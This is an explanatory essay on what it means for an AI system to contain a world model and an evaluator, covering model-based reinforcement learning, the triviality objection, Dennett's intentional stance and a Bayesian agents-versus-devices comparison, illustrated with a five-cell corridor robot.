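# When a system counts as containing a world model and an evaluator

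## What it means to say that a system models the world and evaluates outcomes

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a part or aspect of a system that represents the state of its environment, or what would follow from an action. An evaluator is a part or aspect of a system that ranks predicted outcomes and so determines which action the system takes. A conventional chess program has both. It simulates possible moves and scores the resulting positions, and anyone who reads the source code can point to the lines that do each. Most of today's leading AI systems are large neural networks, which get their behaviour from training. It is much less clear what it would mean for one of these to contain a world model and an evaluator, or how anyone could check.

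The idea that a system can contain a world model and an evaluator is older than today's neural networks. The psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that the human mind builds small-scale models of reality and uses them to anticipate events, and philosophers have long argued over what it takes for something to have beliefs (roughly, a world model) and desires (roughly, an evaluator). The question has practical importance in AI safety because many arguments that a capable AI could be dangerous assume that it has both.

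### Systems with the parts built in

The claim is easiest to understand where engineers put the parts there on purpose, as they do in model-based reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning means learning by trial and error which actions bring in the most reward, a number that the system receives after each step. The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state s and the system takes an action a. A transition function T gives the probability of each possible next state s′, and a reward function R gives the reward. Rewards that come later count for less, by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. The value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward that the system can expect if it takes that action and then carries on in its usual way. It obeys the Bellman equation, in which E stands for the expected value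 and a′ for the action that the system takes next:

Q(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ Q(s′, a′) ]

A system can learn to act well in this setting with or without a model of T. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), defines a model as reversible access to the environment's dynamics. An algorithm with a model can predict what would follow from any action in any state, then go back to the same state and try a different action. A model-free algorithm has to continue from the state its last action led to, as people do in real life. One common model-free method keeps an estimate of Q for every state and action and takes the action with the highest estimate. It can therefore rank actions without predicting which state comes next.

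Model-based methods predict the results of actions, and they differ in which parts they learn. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, is given the rules as its model and learns a policy and a value function, which estimates how good a position is in the long run. Dyna, an algorithm from 1991, learns the model as well. Other systems learn only a model and use it to work out each action when they need it. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which did much to popularize the term in deep learning, divides its agent into a large network and a small controller. The large network is first trained to predict the agent's surroundings, without being given a task. The controller is then trained to do a task using what the large network has learned.

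Such a system may run a search each time it chooses an action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes a typical version. The system uses its learned model to predict where various sequences of actions would end up, say ten steps ahead. It ranks these predicted outcomes by their distance from its internal representation of the goal and searches for the sequence that ends closest. It then carries out only the first action of that sequence, observes what happened, and plans again.

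In systems like these the designers decide where the model is and how it learns, so that there is "no mystery involved", as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) put it in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*

Even so, model-based reinforcement learning does not always keep the parts separate. Moerland and colleagues use the term "implicit model-based RL" for methods that fold model learning, planning or both into one large optimisation, without defining each as its own step. Engineers can also remove planning from the deployed system by using a learned model as a simulator, training a policy inside it, and deploying the policy alone. Zhu describes the optimisation in such cases as amortised into the policy, which then chooses actions directly, without search.

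### The extension to systems trained in other ways

The disputed claim goes much further. It holds that a very capable AI would contain a world model and an evaluator even if its designers trained it in some other way and never gave it separate parts. Large language models are the obvious candidates. Their developers train them to predict the next word or word-fragment of a text, then adjust them with further training that often includes reinforcement learning. The developers don't build in a predictor of consequences or a ranking of outcomes, so if a language model has either, it developed during training.

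Wentworth (2022) gives one of the better-known statements of the claim in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*. He conjectures that if a system robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small set of the many possible states, it very likely has an internal world model and an internal search process, with the probability approaching 1 as the system gets larger or optimises harder. By a search process he means a subsystem that takes in a goal, from a fairly wide range of possible goals, and returns a plan that does well on that goal. This is broader than listing actions and scoring each one, which he calls brute-force search. The world model is another subsystem, which takes in observations and answers queries from the search process. He leaves open what those queries look like.

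Nobody had proved such a theorem at the time, and Thomas Kwa had offered $5,000 to anyone who could find a precise statement of it and prove it before Wentworth did. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024), by a small team at that year's AI Safety Camp, splits the structure into a world model, a planning module that proposes actions and a representation of the agent's values. It describes the result as not yet even a conjecture, because most of the objects in it still lack definitions. *General agents need world models* (2025) approaches the same issue from reinforcement learning. It considers whether there is "a model-free shortcut to human-level AI", and offers a proof that agents which do well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model.

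One reason for doubt is that a system can do its job even when it is hard to say where any world model would be. A comment under Wentworth's post imagines a computer that sends out simple robots each day to gather some resource. Every evening it keeps the designs that gathered the most and builds more like them. This is a basic evolutionary algorithm, and the robots do improve, but it is unclear where the system's world model or planning is. To speed up the process, the computer could train a predictor on video from the robots to forecast how a given design would perform, then search for designs with good forecasts. This second version clearly has a world model and a search. But it was introduced as a faster way to do what the first version already did, so the example leaves open whether capable systems in general must end up looking like the second.

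The claim matters little if it holds only for some unusual kind of system. Dovetail, a research group that studies the theory of agents, points out on its page *Agent structure problem* that if the claim holds broadly, an observer could learn something about how agent-like a system is inside from good performance alone. If the claim is false, there could be systems that perform reliably across many environments without being built like agents, and Dovetail expects those to be less dangerous.

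### What counts as a world model

People use the term "world model" for different things. Zhu finds it applied to models of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators and networks that predict observations and actions together, and notes that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines the term more narrowly, as a model that predicts how the environment changes and how the change depends on the agent's actions. Li and colleagues require only that a network represent the current state of the world in some nontrivial way, whether or not it can simulate an action. In their example, a network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner from camera images uses a world model if its internal activity contains the robot's position on a simplified floor plan and the motor commands depend on the images through that position.

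A system can model the world in the first sense but not the second. For example, it might track where it is but have no way to work out where a left turn would take it. The broad definition at the head of this section covers both senses, but arguments about planning usually depend on the second, because a system cannot rank the outcomes of its actions unless it represents them.

### A robot in a corridor

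A small example makes the remaining terms exact. A robot stands in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5. A charger is in either cell 1 or cell 5, and a lamp shows which. At each step the robot can move left, move right or stay, and if it moves into an end wall it remains in the same cell. It observes its own cell and the state of the lamp, so there are ten possible observations.

A policy is the full mapping from what a system observes to what it does, whatever computation lies behind it. With ten observations and three actions there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, policies that always give the same answer to the same observation. This one takes the robot to the charger and keeps it there:

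| Lamp | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charger at cell 1 | stay | left | left | left | left |
| Charger at cell 5 | right | right | right | right | stay |

Three systems have exactly this policy.

For each action, System A predicts which cell the robot would be in next and scores that cell by its closeness to the charger. It then takes the action with the best score. This is Zhu's planning loop with a horizon of one step. Say the robot is in cell 3 and the lamp shows the charger at cell 5. Going left leads to cell 2, three steps from the charger, for a score of −3. Staying scores −2 and going right scores −1, so the robot goes right. When the robot is already at the charger, staying and walking into the wall tie because they lead to the same cell, and A chooses to stay.

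Closeness to the charger serves as a value function here. If the robot got a reward of 1 for every step that it began at the charger and 0 otherwise, looking one step ahead at the reward alone would not help it choose an action from cell 3, because no action there reaches the charger in one step. But with a discount factor of γ, a cell d steps away is worth γᵈ times as much as the charger's own cell, so ranking cells by long-run value gives the same order as ranking them by closeness.

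System B is a lookup table that stores the right action for every input and computes nothing else. It has ten rows, one for each combination of cell and lamp state. Someone could fill them in by running System A ten times and writing down the answers.

System C is a neural network that takes the cell and the lamp state as input and outputs an action. After training, it gives the same ten answers as the other two systems, but nobody knows how it computes them.

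A decomposition describes a policy as a world model, an evaluator and a rule that picks the best-ranked action. M(o, a) is the outcome that the world model predicts if the system observes o and does a, and V is the evaluator's score. For each o, the policy picks the action a that makes V(M(o, a)) largest. In System A, this is also how the program works. B and C have the same policy as A, so the description fits their behaviour just as well. The triviality objection is that every policy has such a decomposition, so we learn nothing about a system from the fact that its policy has one.

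### Behaviour and internals

The sentence "the robot predicts where it will go and picks the cell nearest the charger" can be a claim about behaviour or about internals. As a claim about behaviour, it means that the robot acts as it would if it did these things, which is true of all three systems. As a claim about internals, it means that something in the robot does the predicting and something in it does the ranking. This is true of System A by construction, but whether it is true of B and C depends on what counts as "something in the robot".

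*Behavior versus structure*, another page from Dovetail, uses sorting to illustrate the gap. Quicksort and bubblesort turn any list into the same sorted list, but they use different steps and take different amounts of time. A mathematical function is only a set of input-output pairs, and infinitely many algorithms implement each computable function. Running time and code length are properties of the algorithm, so knowing the function is not enough to determine them.

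The difference starts to matter when a system gets an input that nobody has tried. If we add a sixth cell to the corridor, System B has no row for it. System A still has rules for predicting the next cell and scoring it, so it computes an answer, though that answer may be wrong if its predictor still has the wall in the old place. We can't tell from the ten known answers what System C would do.

Researchers disagree on whether a system must have particular internals to count as modeling the world and evaluating outcomes, or whether behavior is enough. Li and colleagues look to internals. They observe that one could easily write a program that predicts every next board in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, and they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. Wentworth gives "no credit" to any proof that a system merely behaves as if it had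 a world model. Other researchers test for a world model by how well a system predicts or performs, and some philosophers hold that a system is an agent just if its behavior can be predicted by attributing beliefs and goals to it.

There are three proposed criteria for when a system has a world model and an evaluator. By the intentional-stance criterion, which comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a system has them if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. By the causal criterion, it has them if some of its internal states stand for predictions and rankings, and forcing one of those states to a new value changes the system's actions as the new prediction or ranking would require. By the modularity criterion, it has them if it divides into a part that predicts and a part that ranks, and the two parts interact little and can be changed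 separately.

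## The triviality objection: any policy can be redescribed as a model plus an evaluator

The triviality objection rests on a very short construction. Take any policy p, which assigns an action p(o) to every observation o, and define a world model and an evaluator for it like this:

M(o, a) = (o, a)

V(o, a) = 1 if a = p(o), and 0 otherwise

The model returns the observation o and the action unchanged, and this pair serves as the outcome. The evaluator scores the outcome 1 if the action is p(o), the one that policy p takes given o, and 0 otherwise. Only p(o) scores 1, so a rule that picks the best-scoring action picks p(o). This works for any policy p, however the system computes it.

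In the corridor, the robot's observation contains its cell and the lamp, which is everything there is to know about its situation, so state and observation come to the same thing. Here is the construction for three of the ten rows of System B, the lookup table:

| Observation | Stored action | Score of left | Score of stay | Score of right | Action picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 3, charger at cell 5 | right | 0 | 0 | 1 | right |
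| Cell 3, charger at cell 1 | left | 1 | 0 | 0 | left |
| Cell 1, charger at cell 1 | stay | 0 | 1 | 0 | stay |

The other seven rows work the same way. The same method would also work for a robot that always moves left, or for one whose table someone filled in by rolling a die. An evaluator of this kind is a list of ten rows with a single 1 in each, and there are 59,049 such lists, one for each possible policy.

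We could equally well put the policy into the world model. Let the model return "good" if a = p(o) and "bad" otherwise, and let the evaluator rank "good" above "bad". Every policy then has the same evaluator, and policies differ only in their models. So behaviour alone does not even determine which of the two parts holds the information about the policy.

### Utility functions that fit any behaviour

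A system with a memory may act differently in the same place depending on what happened earlier. The construction covers this too, if o stands for the whole history of what the system has observed and done. People have raised the triviality objection in this form against arguments about AI risk.

Those arguments often begin from the idea that a highly capable AI would act as if it maximised expected utility, meaning the average of some numerical score over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Its support comes from coherence arguments. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap. After three swaps she can end up with her original drink and three pennies less. A capable system would presumably avoid such losses, and a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern shows that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency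 conditions chooses as an expected-utility maximiser would. The theorem does not show that such a system must have goals in the ordinary sense and pursue them.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to that last step. A utility function can assign 1 whenever a system does what its policy would do after the history so far, and 0 otherwise. The system then gets the highest possible score by following its policy. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces Shah's argument to two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that maximising some utility function does not make a system goal-directed. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that twitches around, and points out that others had made the underlying observation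 before Shah. Even the woman with the drinks is consistent if her utility function covers histories, since she may like going round the circle.

The construction needs a small change when utility adds up over time and an episode can end early. A system might then gain by departing from its policy once, if that delayed the end of the episode and left more steps in which to collect utility. Setting the utility permanently to 0 after the first departure removes this incentive.

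*Comment on Coherence arguments* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound, but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. AI Impacts rejects his conclusion and argues that coherence does push systems towards having goals. I think the objection survives both replies in a limited form. The theorem supports the claim about goals only if there is also a reason to expect the system's utility to depend on how the world turns out. Training may well provide that reason. Reinforcement learning rewards results, so a policy that wastes money going in circles will usually score badly, and training will change it. But this is a fact about how people build AI systems, and it doesn't follow from the consistency conditions alone.

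### Planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes the same problem in inferring human preferences. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a person's reward function from their behavior. It usually assumes that people act optimally, or optimally apart from random noise, but people also make systematic mistakes. An observer therefore has to infer both the reward function and the planner that turns it into a policy. The reward function corresponds to the evaluator, and the planner covers the rest, including the person's biases and false beliefs.

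Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who knows exactly how the environment works and knows the person's entire policy, which is deterministic, so there is nothing more to learn by watching. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the policy if the planner, given that reward function, outputs that policy. Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner paired with that reward function is compatible with the policy. As they note, the proof is trivial, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output the policy.

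Three compatible pairs are especially easy to build:

- An indifferent planner, which outputs the policy whatever the reward function, paired with a reward of 0 for everything.
- A greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for the action that the policy takes and 0 for all others. This is the trivial construction again.
- An anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, paired with the same rewards negated. The policy's own action now gets −1, the lowest reward on offer, so the planner takes it.

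The negation trick also works on sensible pairs. System A's ten answers fit two robots equally well: one that values closeness to the charger and always picks the best action, and one that values distance from the charger and always picks the worst.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the three pairs above. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. Running a planner on its reward function produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. The three pairs need hardly any code beyond the policy, so they are among the simplest compatible pairs. Finding the action with the highest reward, for example, takes a loop and a comparison. Negating both the planner and the reward function also adds little code, so a sensible description of a person is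 about as simple as the perverse one this produces.

This result depends on the programming language. In a contrived language, the sensible pair could have the one-character code "0" while all its rivals had very long ones. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language. Roughly speaking, this is a language in which turning any compatible pair into one of the three easy ones, or into its own negation, takes at most c extra characters. They rely on intuition for how small c has to be.

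They conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is more complex than the easy ones, and they support this with informal arguments. A realistic description of a person has to state how large each bias is. In one experiment on anchoring, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and a full description would have to include the fact that the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures, and one person may change their mind about them. If so, a sensible pair contains much information that the policy does not, and a search for the shortest description will not select it. In a short talk on the result, Armstrong said that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be ones like "humans are fully rational", which implies that every decision anyone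 makes is the best possible.

People nevertheless judge each other's preferences and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others probably want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody could get them from observation alone.

Physicists face a similar ambiguity when they divide a system's history into laws and starting conditions, but they seem to manage because they can watch the same laws operate from many different starting conditions. Their apparent success doesn't show that the argument here proves too much, because an observer who has only a policy cannot give the same planner a second reward function and see what it does. With System A this would be easy, because anyone can edit the line of code that scores the cells. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems do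 not rule out that kind of progress, since they concern an observer who sees only behaviour.

### Rocks, walls and programs

According to an older argument in philosophy, looking at the machinery may not help, because internal states are as easy to redescribe as behaviour. In an appendix to a 1988 book, the philosopher Hilary Putnam claimed to prove that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, a simple program with a finite list of states and a rule for which state follows which. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) reconstructs the proof and replies to it.

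Putnam's example is an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. We can divide a rock's history from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute intervals. According to Putnam, the rock's exact physical condition never repeats, because signals from natural clocks in its surroundings keep changing it. So we can let a stand for any condition the rock passes through in minutes 1, 3, 5 and 7, and b for any condition in minutes 2, 4 and 6. The rock then goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, which matches the automaton's sequence exactly. A different grouping of the same conditions would match a different automaton.

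Searle reached a similar conclusion about the wall behind him in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* He argued that some pattern of molecule movements in the wall has the same structure as Wordstar, a word processor of the time, so by the standard definition of computation, the wall is running Wordstar. A big enough wall is running every program, including any that the brain runs.

Applying the argument to world models would make the triviality objection much stronger. A rock or a lookup table would go through the steps of predicting and ranking just as much as System A does, if someone chose the right way to group its physical states.

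Chalmers objects that Putnam's mapping covers only what actually happened, which in his terms is one trace of the program. A system implements an automaton only if being in a state matching A would lead it to a state matching B, however it reached the first state. If the sun had warmed the rock a little more at 12:03, the rock might have ended up in a state that matches nothing in the automaton. The automaton may also have states that never came up during those seven minutes, and the mapping doesn't specify what the rock would do in those. Some critics object instead that "whatever the rock was like in minutes 1, 3, 5 and 7" is not a natural physical state. Chalmers does not rely on this objection because he doubts that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support it.

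The requirement is surprisingly easy to meet. Suppose the system contains a clock, which runs reliably through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Each dial setting gives a new run of the clock, and we can match each run to a part of the automaton that earlier runs did not cover. Every system with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton that takes no input. Chalmers concludes that such automata are the wrong tool for describing a mind, since each can only follow a fixed sequence of states once started.

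Adding inputs helps, because the system must now respond correctly to inputs that it never received. But a system that records all its inputs can still meet this requirement, because each possible series of inputs leaves it in a different physical state, which we can match to the state the automaton would be in after the same inputs. Chalmers considers one automaton that always outputs 0, and another that works out whether a number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If the first has a dial and a record of its inputs, it counts as implementing the second. He finds this counterintuitive, and notes that it may let a giant lookup table implement any automaton with the same inputs and outputs.

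He then adds structure within the states. In a combinatorial-state automaton, each state consists of several components, and the next value of a component may depend on the others. To implement one, a physical system must have a separate region for each component and make the correct transition for every combination of values, including combinations that never occur. A record of inputs is no longer enough for a false implementation, because every component would have to record the previous values of all the others. With three components, the system would have to triple in size at every step, making it about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after 100 steps.

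Chalmers admits that a system that could grow at such a rate would pass his test, although he thinks it should fail. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but does not work out what that would mean. He also shows that the components must be independent of each other in some sense. If arbitrary global patterns could count as components, the test for the structured automaton would be no stronger than the test for an unstructured one. Requiring each component to occupy a separate region is the easiest way to prevent this, but he thinks a looser condition might be enough, since a computer with virtual memory can keep the same component in different places at different times.

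Searle had already conceded that a tighter definition of computation could probably rule out the claim that a wall runs Wordstar. He thought a deeper problem would remain, because a physical state counts as a computational state only relative to someone who interprets it that way. Chalmers accepts a weak version of this: most systems implement several automata at once, and an observer can choose which to talk about. But he holds that whether a system implements a given automaton is objective. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop disputes Chalmers's appeal to what a system would have done in other circumstances and defends a weaker result in Putnam's style.

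Tim Maudlin, cited by Chalmers, asks whether blocking a connection in a currently idle part of the brain could change what the person is experiencing. It seems odd that it could. This is a real puzzle about consciousness, but it has much less bearing on world models and evaluators, because people attribute those to a system largely to say what it would do in circumstances that have not arisen.

Researchers who study neural networks now face a version of the same problem. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define implementation relative to a class of permitted translations between a system's variables and an algorithm's. The class might contain only linear functions, or every function. They warn that looser constraints may admit too many claims about what a system represents, and there is a proof that a causal test becomes trivial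 if the translation is unrestricted.

### What the objection proves

The construction is valid. If anything may count as an outcome and any function may count as an evaluator, every policy can be decomposed into a model and an evaluator, so we learn nothing about a system from the mere fact that its policy has such a decomposition.

Even a modest restriction changes this. Suppose the outcome of an action has to be the cell the robot would really be in next, together with the state of the lamp, and the robot must move to whichever reachable cell has the highest score. A robot might pace between cells 2 and 3, going right from 2 and left from 3, while the lamp shows the charger at cell 5. The move right requires cell 3 to score higher than cell 2, and the move left requires the reverse. No evaluator can satisfy both requirements, so this policy has no decomposition that meets the restriction.

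Two patterns cause all the failures. In one, the robot steps from each of two neighbouring cells into the other, as the pacing robot does. In the other, it remains in place in both of two neighbouring cells, so each would have to outscore the other. For one state of the lamp, there are 3⁵, or 243, ways to assign actions to the five cells, and 61 of them avoid both patterns. For both lamp states together, 61², or 3,721, of the 59,049 policies avoid them, about 6 per cent. The claim that a robot's policy has a decomposition of this kind would therefore be false of most policies. The count assumes that no two reachable cells have equal scores. If ties were allowed and the robot could break them however it liked, an evaluator that gave every cell the same score would again fit all 59,049 policies, because the tie-breaking rule alone would determine the robot's actions.

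The existence of a trivial decomposition also doesn't show that the others are trivial. Any finite set of points with distinct x-coordinates lies on some polynomial curve, but it can still be informative to learn that the points lie on a straight line. The line lets us predict the next point, and we can describe it with two numbers however many points there are.

Nobody can write down the trivial evaluator without already having the policy. Each of its ten rows records one of three actions, so specifying it takes as much information as specifying the policy, a choice among 59,049 possibilities. Suppose we have watched the robot in nine of the ten situations and want to predict what it will do in the tenth. Three trivial evaluators fit what we have seen, one for each action the robot might take next, and the construction gives us no reason to prefer any of them. The hypothesis that the robot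 moves to the cell nearest the charger fits the same nine observations and also predicts the tenth action.

That description can still be wrong about what is inside the robot, as it is for System B, which contains only a table. A decomposition can therefore misdescribe the mechanism even when it is a far from trivial account of behaviour.

### Three ways to limit the mapping

We therefore have to restrict what counts as a decomposition if the claim that a system contains a world model and an evaluator is to be worth arguing about. The intentional-stance criterion requires the decomposition to improve predictions, the causal criterion requires its parts to play a causal role, and the modularity criterion requires them to be separable.

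Under a requirement of predictive gain, a decomposition counts only if it predicts behaviour that was not used to construct it. Dennett's intentional stance relies on this kind of requirement. The trivial construction fails it, as the tenth observation shows. Systems A, B and C all pass in the five-cell corridor because they behave identically there.

If the model and evaluator must play a causal role, changing a prediction or a score inside the system must change the action to match. Suppose the robot in System A is in cell 3 and the charger is in cell 5. If someone changes the predicted result of going right from cell 4 to cell 1, the score for going right drops from −1 to −4. Staying now has the best score, −2, so the robot stays where it is. System B has no predicted cell to change. Someone could change the stored action in that row, but this would only replace one answer with another.

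A further requirement is that the predictor and the evaluator be separable, meaning that we can change either one without changing the other. In System A, we can reverse the sign of the score with one edit. The robot then uses the same predictions to move away from the charger, or stays where it is if it is already at the far end of the corridor. To get the same behaviour from System B, we would have to rewrite all ten rows.

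## The intentional-stance criterion: attribution by predictive success

We can often predict what people will do without knowing anything about their brains. If a man sees a brick flying at him, he will duck, because he believes it will hit him and would rather it didn't. Nobody could get the same prediction by tracing the light from the brick to his eye and the signals from his eye to his legs. Dennett calls predicting from beliefs and wants the intentional stance. The observer treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants. An observer taking the physical stance instead predicts from the laws of physics and what the system is made of, while one taking the design stance predicts that it will do what its designers intended.

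By the intentional-stance criterion, a system has beliefs and goals if treating it as having them predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives do, or nearly as well with far less work. On this view, the world model and the evaluator are aspects of how the system behaves, and they don't have to be identifiable inside it.

### Why Dennett calls the patterns real

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, denies that this makes beliefs a convenient fiction. He compares them to centres of gravity, which are abstract but which physicists have good reason to take seriously. He contrasts these with "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost, which is exactly defined but useless.

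Dennett separates the two kinds by compression. Suppose a grid of 900 black and white dots forms five black squares, with some random specks. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending "ten black, ten white, and so on", followed by a list of the exceptions, takes far fewer. For him, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. Pure noise has no such description. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, starts from the same idea and holds that these regularities exist objectively because the compressibility of data is a mathematical fact.

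A footnote in *Real Patterns* applies directly to the triviality objection. Suppose we give each picture a name and send only the name, such as the letter F. This saves no bits, because the naming scheme has to cover every possible picture of 900 dots, and for that the names need 900 bits. The trivial evaluator for the corridor robot is a name in this sense, so it compresses nothing.

Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and every other cell goes off. In principle, someone could use these rules to build a general-purpose computer out of cells and have it play chess against itself. An observer could predict white's next move by applying the rules to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks, or she could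 work out the best move and predict that the computer will make it. The second method is riskier, since the chess program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine, but she can do it in her head. Although nothing in this world is hidden and its physics is completely known, an observer who knew only the physics would not recognise that a chess game was being played.

Robert Nozick made a similar point by imagining an extraterrestrial that could compute every physical cause and effect around it and so would not need the intentional stance. According to *Dennett y el realismo fisicista*, Dennett held that someone who never takes the higher-level perspective misses something real.

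He also argues that beliefs, on his account, do have effects. A restaurant sign reading "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing what the sign means to passers-by will alter the crowd more reliably than changing its colour or lettering. Experimenters can vary the meaning and watch the result, which is how they normally test for causes.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held the stricter view that beliefs are real only if the pattern in behaviour matches a pattern of structures in the brain. Dennett replies that natural selection and learning can produce orderly behaviour without any explicit rule behind it, just as a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them. On his view, a trained network could count as evaluating outcomes even if no researcher found a list of outcomes inside it.

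Dennett accepts that his view can leave it unsettled what someone believes. Suppose Brown and Jones each have a scheme for predicting what their friend Ella will do. Both do much better than chance, and when they disagree, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones is. Each attributes his own errors to noise. If neither can improve his scheme by studying those errors, Dennett thinks the two schemes would pick out different but equally real patterns, and there may be no further fact about which one describes Ella's real beliefs.

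### Agents and devices

*Real Patterns* does not say how to score one description against another. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, supply a method. They call a system a device if we describe it directly by its responses to inputs, and an agent if we describe it by what it is trying to achieve. Any system can be described both ways, so they calculate which description makes the observed behaviour more probable:

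1. List the possible devices, each a rule that gives probabilities for the next action after any history, and give each a prior weight.
2. List the possible goals and give each a prior weight. For each goal, work out the best actions in the environment. Assume that an agent with that goal takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and makes a mistake with probability ε.
3. Calculate the probability of the observed actions under the whole set of devices, D, and under the whole set of agents, G, averaging by the weights.
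4. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent as G / (G + D).

The experiment applied this method to a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the balloons. A device could react only to its last move and the contents of the cell ahead, which still allows about 10¹⁴ deterministic devices. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of probability, so a lower score means a better description.

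| What the triangle does | Device score | Agent score |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Heads for one balloon, then changes to another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

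The gap of 6.85 in the second row means odds of about 940 to 1. The route to the blue balloon is inefficient but still counts as an agent's behavior, because that balloon is hard to reach by reacting to one cell at a time.

The result for the triangle that changes course depends on which agents the observer considers. The score of 30.30 comes from agents that may switch goals along the way. For agents that keep one goal throughout, the score is 92.14, and the method favours the device description. In the last row, Bayes' rule gives the device description a probability of 0.92, but guessing each of the four moves with equal probability would score 138.6, better than either description. The method only compares the two descriptions with each other, so it can favour one even when neither predicts well.

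Orseau and colleagues also discuss some cases informally. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain its parabolic path, but Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. They think there is a strong case for taking the intentional stance toward AlphaGo's policy network, which plays good Go even without search. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, while its goal of winning at Go takes a few words to state. They describe the network as entirely reactive, so in their view an agent need not look ahead.

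### The comparison in the corridor

The corridor robot is simple enough that we can do the calculation by hand. Suppose we have seen its choice in all ten situations. If it is a device, assume that all 3¹⁰ = 59,049 tables are equally likely. Only one table matches what we saw, so the probability of the ten choices is 1/59,049.

If it is an agent, let there be ten equally likely goals. Five are to be in a particular cell, whatever the lamp shows. The other five are to reach the charger, the end opposite the charger, the cell next to the charger or the cell next to the opposite end, or to remain wherever it is. Assume for now that agents make no mistakes, and that they stay still if moving would make no difference. Only the charger goal fits all ten choices, so their probability is 1/10. The ratio is

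(1/10) ÷ (1/59,049) ≈ 5,905

With even prior odds, the agent description is favored by about 5,905 to 1. Watching the robot repeat these choices would not raise this figure, because the charger goal and the table that matches all ten choices both predict every repeat perfectly. All the evidence came from new situations, in which the goal made a definite prediction and the tables as a group gave each action one chance in three.

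We can allow for mistakes, as Orseau and colleagues do, by averaging over every error rate from 0 to 1. Ten perfect choices then have a probability of 1/11 under the right goal, and the odds fall to roughly 540 to 1. If one of the ten choices had been wrong, the odds would be about 27 to 1.

The priors matter much more. The next table goes back to agents that make no mistakes and changes one assumption at a time.

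| Assumptions | Odds for the agent description |
|---|---|
| Even prior odds, ten goals, all tables equally likely | 5,905 to 1 |
| Prior odds of 1,000 to 1 against agents | about 6 to 1 |
| 1,000 equally likely goals, one of which fits | 59 to 1 |
| One equally likely goal for every possible policy | 1 to 1 |
| Half the device weight on ten simple rules, one of which fits | 2 to 1 |

The fourth row illustrates the triviality objection. If the list of goals includes "do exactly what table 31,807 does" and a matching goal for every other table, the agent description always fits, so its fit does not count in its favor. The fifth row illustrates the thermostat problem. The rule "Go the way the lamp points and stop at the wall" describes the robot without mentioning a goal, and an observer who expects devices to follow short rules has little reason to prefer the agent description.

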